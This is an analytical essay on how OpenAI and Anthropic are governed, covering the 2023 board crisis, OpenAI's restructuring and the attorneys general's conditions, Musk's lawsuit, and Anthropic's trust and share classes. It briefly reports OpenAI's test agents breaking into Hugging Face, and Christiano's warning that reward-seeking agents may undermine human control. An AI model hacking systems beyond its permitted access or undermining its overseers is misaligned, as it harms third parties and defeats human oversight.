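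One allegation concerned OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about using it. Musk's lawyers also contended that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, their paid expert witness and a former dean of Columbia Law School, said that a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. But he was assuming that the lawyers' account was true. Sutskever conceded that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had opposed it.

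The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. The directors feared that Altman would not reliably tell them if a model were too dangerous to release, though none of this testimony shows that they thought any particular model was too dangerous in November 2023. A board that depends on its chief executive for information can reasonably treat his honesty as a safety issue, while a law firm describes the same worry as a breakdown in trust.

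### Why the legal power did not hold

No court reversed the dismissal, and Altman's supporters had no legal means to force the directors out. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors were still a majority of the four-member board. They could have kept their seats at a company with almost no employees left.

When executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission, Toner replied, as Sutskever recalled it, that it would be consistent. She had a point, since the nonprofit's purpose was to benefit humanity, not to keep a company alive. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but he was sure that these did not qualify. Once the directors were unwilling to lose the company, anyone who could credibly threaten a mass departure of its staff had power over them.

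The directors made that threat easier to organise by explaining so little. Their Sunday statement added almost nothing to Friday's beyond a complaint about Altman's "lack of transparency". Meanwhile, McCauley testified, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing an "evil coup". Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. In their letter, the employees attacked the process the board had used to remove Altman, which suggests that the directors' silence did damage.

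A better explanation might still have failed. Murati knew the complaints about Altman well, having supplied many of them, and the directors had explained their reasons to her, but she still worked for his return. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also complained that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team how much she had contributed to the decision.

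The employees also had money at stake. Many held equity, and the dismissal endangered a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. This probably influenced some of the signatories, but the evidence is circumstantial. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity, and his lawyer instructed him not to state its value. He told the court that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

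The evidence that Microsoft's offer mattered is firmer. Resigning is risky for an employee who has nowhere to go, but Nadella was offering the whole staff jobs under Altman. The signatories named the new Microsoft subsidiary as their destination. Altman's texts also show him and Nadella together rejecting a compromise that D'Angelo was trying to arrange, and Murati wrote that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Nobody knows how many people would have moved, because the directors gave in first. Still, Microsoft could threaten to take the staff even though it had no vote on the board, and this was probably the decisive pressure.

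The directors might have resisted the pressure on them better if they had had a successor ready. On Friday they had predicted a "seamless transition" under Murati, but by Toner's account Murati did not want the interim job unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. The directors seem not to have secured her support before they announced her appointment. Two other candidates reportedly turned the job down before Shear took it. Murati described him to Altman as "rando twitch guy", and employees complained in their letter that the board had replaced her against the company's interests. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) that Murati later said OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly.

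### The case against the board

On another view, the directors behaved badly and the staff and investors were right to stop them. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Sutskever, who testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. He had accepted Murati's information without checking it, even when she was repeating what someone else had told her, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". His memo suggested people the directors might want to interview, but he recalled no discussion with the directors about doing so.

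Toner's position was also awkward, because in October 2023 she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her from the board. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Altman misled another director about McCauley's view of removing Toner, so the dispute over his honesty was partly about Toner's seat. Sutskever also recalled that she was the director most supportive of the merger with Anthropic. This does not prove that she judged Altman unfairly, but it gave his supporters grounds to suspect that she had, and a slower and more open inquiry might have removed those grounds.

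In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, the law scholars Fried and Reiter argue more broadly that people with the power to put a mission above investors may do too much as well as too little. They think OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out its investors and may have made the company less safe, because some of its most safety-minded researchers, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left to start competitors.

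The danger to investors was real, though they had invested in a company that openly ranked its mission above their returns. The argument about safety is weaker. Sutskever and Murati left in 2024, months after Altman returned, so his reinstatement could explain their departures as easily as his dismissal could. Murati is also an odd example of a researcher driven by safety, given how she described her own complaints.

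The critics are largely right about the process, but the complaints could still have been true even though the board investigated them hastily. A more careful board might have suspended Altman while someone independent checked them. Instead, he returned before the outside investigation was done, and the investigators reported to directors who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought him back.

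## Nonprofit control of a company: OpenAI since 2025

In December 2024, about a year after Altman's return, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. The business would become an ordinary public benefit corporation and control its own operations. The nonprofit would own some of its shares and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit's board would lose the power to dismiss the chief executive, which it had used in 2023.

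OpenAI could not safely do this without the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who both supervise the nonprofit.

### How the attorneys general changed the plan

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan came out. Her office hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", who can't dismiss an executive themselves.

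California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says he investigated OpenAI for about a year and a half (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

In April 2025 a coalition of legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company. Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that no sum of money could serve the nonprofit's purpose better than control of a leading AI company. It also warned that the attorneys general would lose their power to protect the mission, and that the shareholders left to enforce it would mostly want more profit. The letter quoted Altman's testimony to Congress in May 2023, in which he listed nonprofit control and capped profits among the safeguards that kept OpenAI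 focused on its mission. The coalition asked why these had become obstacles a year later.

OpenAI changed course on May 5, 2025, and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Delaware attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. They probably deserve most of the credit, but OpenAI also had its own reason to keep the nonprofit in control. In February, the Financial Times had reported that the company was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights as a defence against a takeover bid from Musk.

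The negotiations went on until October 28, when the restructuring closed. Both offices agreed not to object, and in return OpenAI accepted 20 conditions.

### What the restructuring created

The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation's ordinary shares give it a claim on the company's value, and its Class N shares give it the right to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and if all of that bought new shares, the Foundation's ordinary stake fell from 26% to about 22%. Its Class N shares still gave it the same power over the board.

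OpenAI also removed the caps on investors' returns. Any returns above those caps would have gone to the nonprofit. To make up for this loss, the Foundation got a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not published how many shares, so outsiders can't tell whether the exchange was fair.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the company's old structure, its first restructuring plan and the structure that resulted. The table gives the main points.

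| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Over the management of the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the directors; approval right on safety and security |
| Must most directors be independent? | Yes | No requirement | Yes |
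| Who governs AGI once it exists? | The nonprofit | Not mentioned | The company, subject to the Foundation's powers |
| Profits above the cap | Go to the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No cap |
| What attorneys general can oversee | The nonprofit's control of the whole business | Almost nothing at the company | The Foundation's use of its powers, and the 20 conditions |

The coalition called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" and, in the same sentence, "a substantial improvement" on the first plan. Both judgments are fair, because the first compares the new structure with what OpenAI had promised for years and the second compares it with the plan that nearly went through. Not For Private Gain even suggested that the attorneys general might oversee OpenAI more closely in practice than before, since they now had specific promises to check and regular meetings for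 doing so.

It described the nonprofit's loss of control over AGI as the most regrettable. Under the old arrangements, Microsoft had no rights to AGI technology, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. Microsoft's rights now cover that technology. OpenAI had set up its commercial arm in 2019 to pay for AGI that a nonprofit would govern, and the nonprofit has now given up that role.

The coalition also worried that the warrant would tempt the Foundation to favour speed over caution. This worry seems overstated. As OpenAI describes the warrant, its value depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so a reckless release that raised the share price in 2027 but ended in disaster in 2030 would earn the Foundation nothing extra. The warrant does give the Foundation one more reason to want the company to grow.

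OpenAI's own verdict, in OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, was that the new structure has the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry".

### What the California memorandum requires

The California Department of Justice (2025) set out its terms in a memorandum of 28 clauses. Delaware's conditions are nearly the same.

Clause 2 gives the Foundation's board sole power to appoint the company's directors, and power to remove them. The board keeps these powers as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and the board alone decides whether to give up those shares. Under clause 7, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that vote on directors.

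Under the company's certificate of incorporation, shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain warned that they might use this power against the directors who took the mission most seriously. Given the shareholdings of October 2025, they would have needed about nine-tenths of the shares outside the Foundation to remove a director against its wishes, so they could not have done it without Microsoft. The Foundation would then have chosen the replacement.

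Clause 8 departs furthest from ordinary company law, which usually leaves directors free to trade some safety for some profit. On safety and security issues, the clause requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

It is harder to say how much this binds directors. OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions count as safety and security issues. Releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon must be one. Lobbying against a safety law may well not be, and the coalition regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover it. A director who favours a risky release can also argue that revenue or speed serves the mission. Breaches would be hard to prove, because the clause forbids certain reasons for a decision and directors rarely record such reasons.

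The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, quoted in Fortune, said it would be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither mission explicitly mentions it. Jennings's office seems to read the mission more broadly, since it described the purpose as including AGI's "safe development and distribution". An attorney general who went to court would presumably argue for that reading.

### The Safety and Security Committee

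OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee made recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its first four members. He left the committee that September.

The SSC now has much more formal power. Clause 9 makes it a committee of the Foundation and requires the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security. The contract is necessary because a committee of one corporation has no automatic authority over another. OpenAI must give the contract to the attorney general. It has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so the public knows the SSC's powers only in outline.

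Clause 11 lets the SSC demand safeguards or halt a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI's safety framework sets levels of dangerous capability, and the company tests its models against them. The committee can stop a model that has passed these tests, for instance because it doesn't trust them, so an executive can't treat a pass as final. Its chair testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays.

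The SSC's chair is Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Clause 10 requires the chair to sit on the Foundation's board and bars him from sitting on the company's. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives the information its directors regularly get. The memorandum doesn't bar the SSC's other members from the company's board. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, is a director of the company and, Inside Philanthropy reported, a member of the SSC.

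### Reports, meetings, notice and training

Several clauses are meant to keep the attorney general informed. Clause 17 requires the company to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The general law requires a public benefit corporation only to give its shareholders a statement every two years.

Clause 18 requires senior people from the company to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available twice a year. The clause does not mention the SSC, so an attorney general who wanted to hear from that committee about a dangerous model it had reviewed would have to make a separate request.

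The Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a reduction in its own Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general would still have to persuade a judge to stop the change. Three weeks is short for that, but under clause 20 the notice doesn't count as filed until it includes all the material facts, and the Foundation has to pay for the experts who examine them.

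Clause 21 requires directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training on the duties they owe to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. It's a little odd for an employee of the company to teach directors when to put the nonprofit ahead of the company. Yearly training also seems a modest remedy for a permanent conflict of interest.

The memorandum lists no penalties. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't withdraw unless the attorney general agrees. Bonta's promise not to object also depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information, so its leaders had good reason not to mislead him.

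### How independent the Foundation is

The Foundation holds all these powers, so a lot depends on who its directors are. When the restructuring closed, seven of its eight directors also sat on the company's board. Now nine of eleven do: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. In July 2026, the Foundation announced Vélez and Vince, who run the banks Nubank and BNY, as members of both boards. The other two directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano, sit only on the Foundation's board.

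OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because the outside directors of 2023 complained that they knew too little about the company, and people who sit on the company's board at least see its papers. But the power to remove the company's directors is weak when most of the people who hold it would be voting on their own removal. If a simple majority decides, Kolter and Christiano would need four of the other nine to vote with them.

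Not For Private Gain (2026) found that six of the ten directors then in office also had business ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's Quora is a major customer, and so are Vélez's and Vince's banks. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, while Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras.

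None of this necessarily breaks the memorandum. Clause 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board easily meets the requirement if "independent" only means not working for the company. In 2023 OpenAI could say that its independent directors held no equity in the company, which was a simpler test that outsiders could check.

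### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on September 9, 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to get AI systems to do what people intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government body that tests frontier models, where he will stay out of all model evaluations and any matters involving OpenAI. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, the OpenAI Foundation said.

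Christiano (2026) gave his reasons the same day in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He wrote that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow very fast. He added that developers train their agents to earn as much reward as they can, which may lead the agents to undermine human control. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these were subjective guesses.

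He did not think OpenAI, or the industry, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He said that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

The *Report Card* suggests that the appointment may have been a publicity move, because it came weeks after OpenAI's agents had hacked another company. That may be right, but companies seeking good publicity rarely appoint a director who says publicly that they are not on track to avoid catastrophe. A better reason to doubt the appointment's significance is that he has only one of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board.

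### Whether OpenAI met its deadlines

OpenAI had until October 28, 2026, a year after its restructuring, to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano joined that board seven weeks before the deadline. His appointment meets Delaware's request for at least two such directors, including the chair of the Safety and Security Committee.

California's wording is slightly different. Clause 14 says that at least one "current" director besides the chair will serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, this required someone already on that board in October 2025 to give up a seat on the company's board. OpenAI seems to have read it that way at first, since its website said that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. It appointed a newcomer instead, so every director who sat on both boards kept both seats. Even the *Report Card*, which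 is hostile to OpenAI, accepts that the appointment met the requirement, so this is probably a quibble, though the literal version would have made the nonprofit's board more independent.

OpenAI had not published the required annual report by early September 2026, when the Not For Private Gain coalition checked. The clause requiring the report gives no date, but the coalition expected the first one around the anniversary in late October, and whether OpenAI met that date is uncertain. The coalition wanted OpenAI to report how often the SSC had used its powers, what staff the committee had, and whether the Foundation would keep control after OpenAI sold shares to the public. The coalition had found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, although clause 13 entitles the Foundation to staff and resources from the company without charge.

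### Musk v. Altman

While the attorneys general negotiated, Musk was trying to enforce the mission himself. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for breach of charitable trust, arguing that they had taken donations for a charity and turned it into a business. He also accused them of unjust enrichment, or profiting at the charity's expense, and Microsoft of helping. Brockman said at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion.

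Musk wanted the court to remove Altman, undo the restructuring and make the defendants pay up to $134 billion to the nonprofit, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. It said Musk had wanted a for-profit arm in 2017, provided he controlled it, and had sued only after starting a competitor.

Much of the argument was about whether Musk had sued within the three years allowed. He left the board in 2018 and filed in February 2024, but he testified that he grasped the full extent of the change only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. OpenAI pointed out that its for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's first $1 billion had been public knowledge since 2019.

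On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of evidence and two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision was up to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted the finding the same day and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk sued in time was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

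The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had breached the mission. Some of the evidence at trial was very embarrassing, but it does not establish that they had. In November 2017, for example, Brockman had written in his journal that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to the nonprofit form if it was going to become a benefit corporation a few months later. The judge had cited that entry when she allowed the case to go to trial.

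The court also left open whether a donor may bring such a case. Bonta, who clearly had the right to sue, had declined to join Musk's suit. A victory for Musk might even have weakened public oversight for a while, because undoing the restructuring would have made the conditions that Bonta and Jennings had attached to it uncertain.

### How the attorneys general have used their position

In its September 2026 review, the coalition Not For Private Gain marked three commitments as potentially broken. These were the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions, the duty to provide the Foundation with staff and resources, and the requirement for an independent majority on the company's board. Its evidence for the first was the attack of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The coalition thought the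 attack was foreseeable and avoidable. It may be right, but a badly run test doesn't show that the directors were thinking about money, or even that they knew about the test. Someone would need the board's papers to establish a breach.

An attorney general can demand documents by subpoena, as Bonta did in September when he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Subpoenas are routine in a formal investigation, but OpenAI had already promised him regular meetings and timely information, so he evidently wanted more than it was volunteering. In November he sued OpenAI and accused it of obstructing the state's inquiries (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

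The suit names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the company it is supposed to control. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its first page California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which apply to any business. Bonta can base his case under those laws on what OpenAI did and told the public. A claim that the directors had put profit ahead of the mission would have required him to prove what they were thinking.

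## A trust that elects directors: Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of the company's seven directors. None of the trustees sits on the board, and Anthropic intends them to have no financial interest in the company. At least on paper, this avoids two problems with OpenAI's structure. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of the company it oversees, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

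Anthropic gave an economic argument for the trust when it announced it in 2023. Directors have good reason to care about the shareholders who elect them, especially when the company also pays them in stock. Customers and suppliers can protect their interests by bargaining over prices and terms. But AI might also do enormous harm or good to people who have no dealings with Anthropic, and those people have no such influence over its directors. Public benefit status doesn't give them any, so Anthropic created the trust to fill the gap as "a different kind of stockholder".

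Anthropic expected the trustees to think about extreme events rather than get involved in ordinary commercial decisions. For instance, they were to make sure that the company's leaders checked future models for catastrophic risks and did not simply race to be first to market.

In most trusts, trustees hold property for the benefit of particular people. The LTBT is a "purpose trust", which instead exists to achieve a purpose (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Its purpose is the same as Anthropic's.

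The trust gained its power in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors, and the number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), which goes through the final prospectus, the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026.

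### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. Before they appoint anyone, they must notify the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, she can do so because the trust controls the board, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" exempt from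 Nasdaq's usual requirement that such committees be independent.

Shah, who chairs the trust, is the only one of the first five trustees still serving. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists three other trustees. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Anthropic had announced the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee in January, but he was no longer listed by October.

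None of these trustees is known for work on keeping AI systems under human control. Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust before Stubbs joined, thought it covered foreign policy and economic disruption well and loss of control less well, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) similarly called the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This worry is reasonable because Anthropic's argument for the trust was mostly about catastrophic risk. The trustees can hire or consult experts, but relying on other people's expertise makes it harder to know when to overrule a confident chief executive.

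Critics also object that the founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier, the law scholar who also wrote about OpenAI's structure, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement might help preserve the mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Four of the five original trustees have left, which weakens the objection somewhat. But the original trustees or their successors chose everyone who came later, and nobody outside the trust has had a vote on its membership since 2023.

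### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's control arrangements changed when it went public in November 2026. The company described its structure to investors as "novel", a fair description given its five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters; 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
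| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters; 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general matters, which include shareholder resolutions and the election of three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four in a separate vote, so ordinary investors can't choose any of the seven. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares in its prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

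According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and the company wanted to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. By Lichtenberg's figures, each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, so the seven own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but they would keep control because it comes from the single Class F share.

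Investors lost their own board seat in the change. Anthropic had created the seat in 2023 so that the board would always include their perspective. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous account of the company just before the offering, reports that investors still had the seat in October 2026. The general vote, which the founders control, now fills it. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the stock but have even less say than a small investor with one Class A share. Their computing and finance contracts with Anthropic give them some leverage, but Zinner found no sign that they had used it to pressure the company.

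The Class F share has two weak points. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and public investors then decide the outcome. It also disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. When the Class F share disappears, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that nobody can replace most of the board in one year.

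### The trustees want a new chief executive

If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they couldn't dismiss him themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They would have to persuade all four of the directors they elect.

Those four directors owe their duties to Anthropic and its shareholders, not to the trust, and might disagree with the trustees, who could then replace them. But Zinner notes that one of the four seats requires an additional approval, so the trustees can be sure of filling only three with people who share their view, which would leave them one vote short.

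An empty seat has the same effect. When loops wrote in early October, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors elected by the trust and three others. The charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would have one in a vote on his own job, but a tied motion to dismiss him would presumably fail.

If the trustees did get four votes, Amodei would lose his job, but he might be able to get it back. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Amodei and his sister are two of the seven founders, so they would need two more for a majority. Anthropic's employees could help to restore him by voting their Class E shares, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave for Microsoft to get Altman back in 2023.

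So the trustees win this dispute if all four of their seats are full, their directors agree with them, and either the founders or the employees accept the result. A chief executive who had lost his colleagues' confidence would be gone quickly, but a popular one would probably survive, as Altman did, and the trustees might lose their power instead.

### Investors want the trust abolished

Anthropic designed the trust so that shareholders could end it. In 2023 it described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power. Anthropic explained that the trust was an experiment, and that people rarely get such experiments right on the first try.

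When loops read the company's certificate of incorporation, it contained no way for shareholders to override the trust. Shareholders could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock, but only if the trust agreed. The power to dissolve the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

Since the offering, outside investors can't win a general vote on their own. Even if every Class A shareholder voted to abolish the trust, they would have only 49.9% of the vote. Their best chance is a disagreement among the founders, because the Class F share would then follow the Class A votes.

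The founders and employees can now override the trust by acting together. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported beforehand that employees would get shares to act as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes the Class E shares as carrying votes on specified protections. This implies that the founders can't overrule the trust alone, which is a real safeguard. Its strength depends on how large a majority of employees the founders need. A high threshold would protect the trust in an ordinary disagreement, but perhaps not in a crisis, because a staff as united as OpenAI's was in 2023 would meet almost any threshold.

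Investors therefore lose this dispute unless the founders take their side. Once the founders are gone, investors can elect three directors, but the trust will still elect four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

### The founders and the trustees disagree over a release

Anthropic's executives have a large advantage if they want to release a model that the trustees think is too dangerous, because the release will go ahead unless someone stops it. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen anything in the prospectus requiring release decisions to go to the board. Anthropic's safety framework has its own rules for these decisions, but the Class T share gives the trustees no vote on them.

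Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The older documents support a weaker claim. They entitle the trust to advance notice of certain major actions, including, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which probably means handing over the model itself rather than selling access to it. The right to notice doesn't include a veto, so the trustees can block a decision only if their directors vote against it.

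Four of the seven directors could order the executives to wait. In October, the directors on the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust fills both their seats, so the directors it elects are well placed to hear about a dangerous model in time.

With one seat empty, however, the board could split three to three on a release. Under the charter that applied before the offering, Amodei would then have had the deciding vote, since a release wouldn't normally give him the conflict of interest that a vote on his own job would, and the executives would have won.

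The trustees are in a worse position if the directors they elected think the model is safe. They would have to remove those directors, find replacements and get at least one of them approved, and Anthropic might release the model months before they finished. The founders win in most realistic versions of this dispute, unless the trust's directors already share the trustees' worries.

### What the trust has done so far

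Most of the trust's known actions are appointments. It put Jay Kreps, the head of a software company, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, on the board. In April 2026 it added Narasimhan, and Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust were now a majority. Five weeks later Kreps stepped down. The trustees had not replaced him by early October, so their appointees were no longer a majority in the months before the largest public offering in history.

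The vacancy doesn't fit well with the idea that the trustees were impatient to use their power, though they may have had good reasons for taking their time.

The trustees also advise Anthropic's board and executives in private. This advice may have changed important decisions, but outsiders can't check. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it said the trust works to "hold Anthropic to its mission". There is no public example of the trustees opposing management and getting their way.

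Secrecy has made even the appointments hard to follow. Anthropic did not announce who had appointed Liddell in February 2026. Kingston first concluded that the trust had, then decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei as one of the trust's directors. Later, loops worked out by elimination that Liddell was the trust's appointee. People who study corporate governance closely should not have to deduce who elected a director.

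The unpublished trust agreement was a more serious problem. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks laboratories' safety practices, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Without the agreement, outsiders could not tell how many shareholders it would take to overrule the trustees. They also couldn't read a separate voting agreement, which might have restricted whom the trust could appoint. Anthropic had been citing the trust as a safeguard for three years by October 22, 2026, but according to Bilanz, the trust's governing terms were still undisclosed on that date, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus.

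Anthropic's best defence is that it had always called the trust an experiment and had not offered it as a model for others. But this is also a reason to publish the terms, since other people can't learn much from an experiment without knowing how it works.

### Can a mission guardian do too much?

AI Lab Watch worried that the trust would be too weak. Fried and Reiter, the law scholars who criticised OpenAI's old board, worry about the opposite problem as well. They call people like Anthropic's trustees mission guardians, because they have the power to put a company's mission ahead of its investors' wishes. Fried and Reiter argue roughly as follows:

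1. OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors who want a profit, and then let people whom those investors did not choose decide how much profit to sacrifice.
2. These guardians don't answer to investors and have no financial incentive to decide well. They may do too little for the mission, but they may also do too much.
3. At Ben & Jerry's and at OpenAI, the guardians did too much. They endangered or harmed investors and also set back their own mission.
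4. Guardians will be more careful if investors can remove them, and if they aren't careful, investors can act.
5. So a company that has guardians should give a supermajority of its investors a "kill switch".

The first two premises are plausible. Anthropic kept its trustees financially disinterested so that they wouldn't profit from a reckless release, but this also means they lose no money if they needlessly stop a good one.

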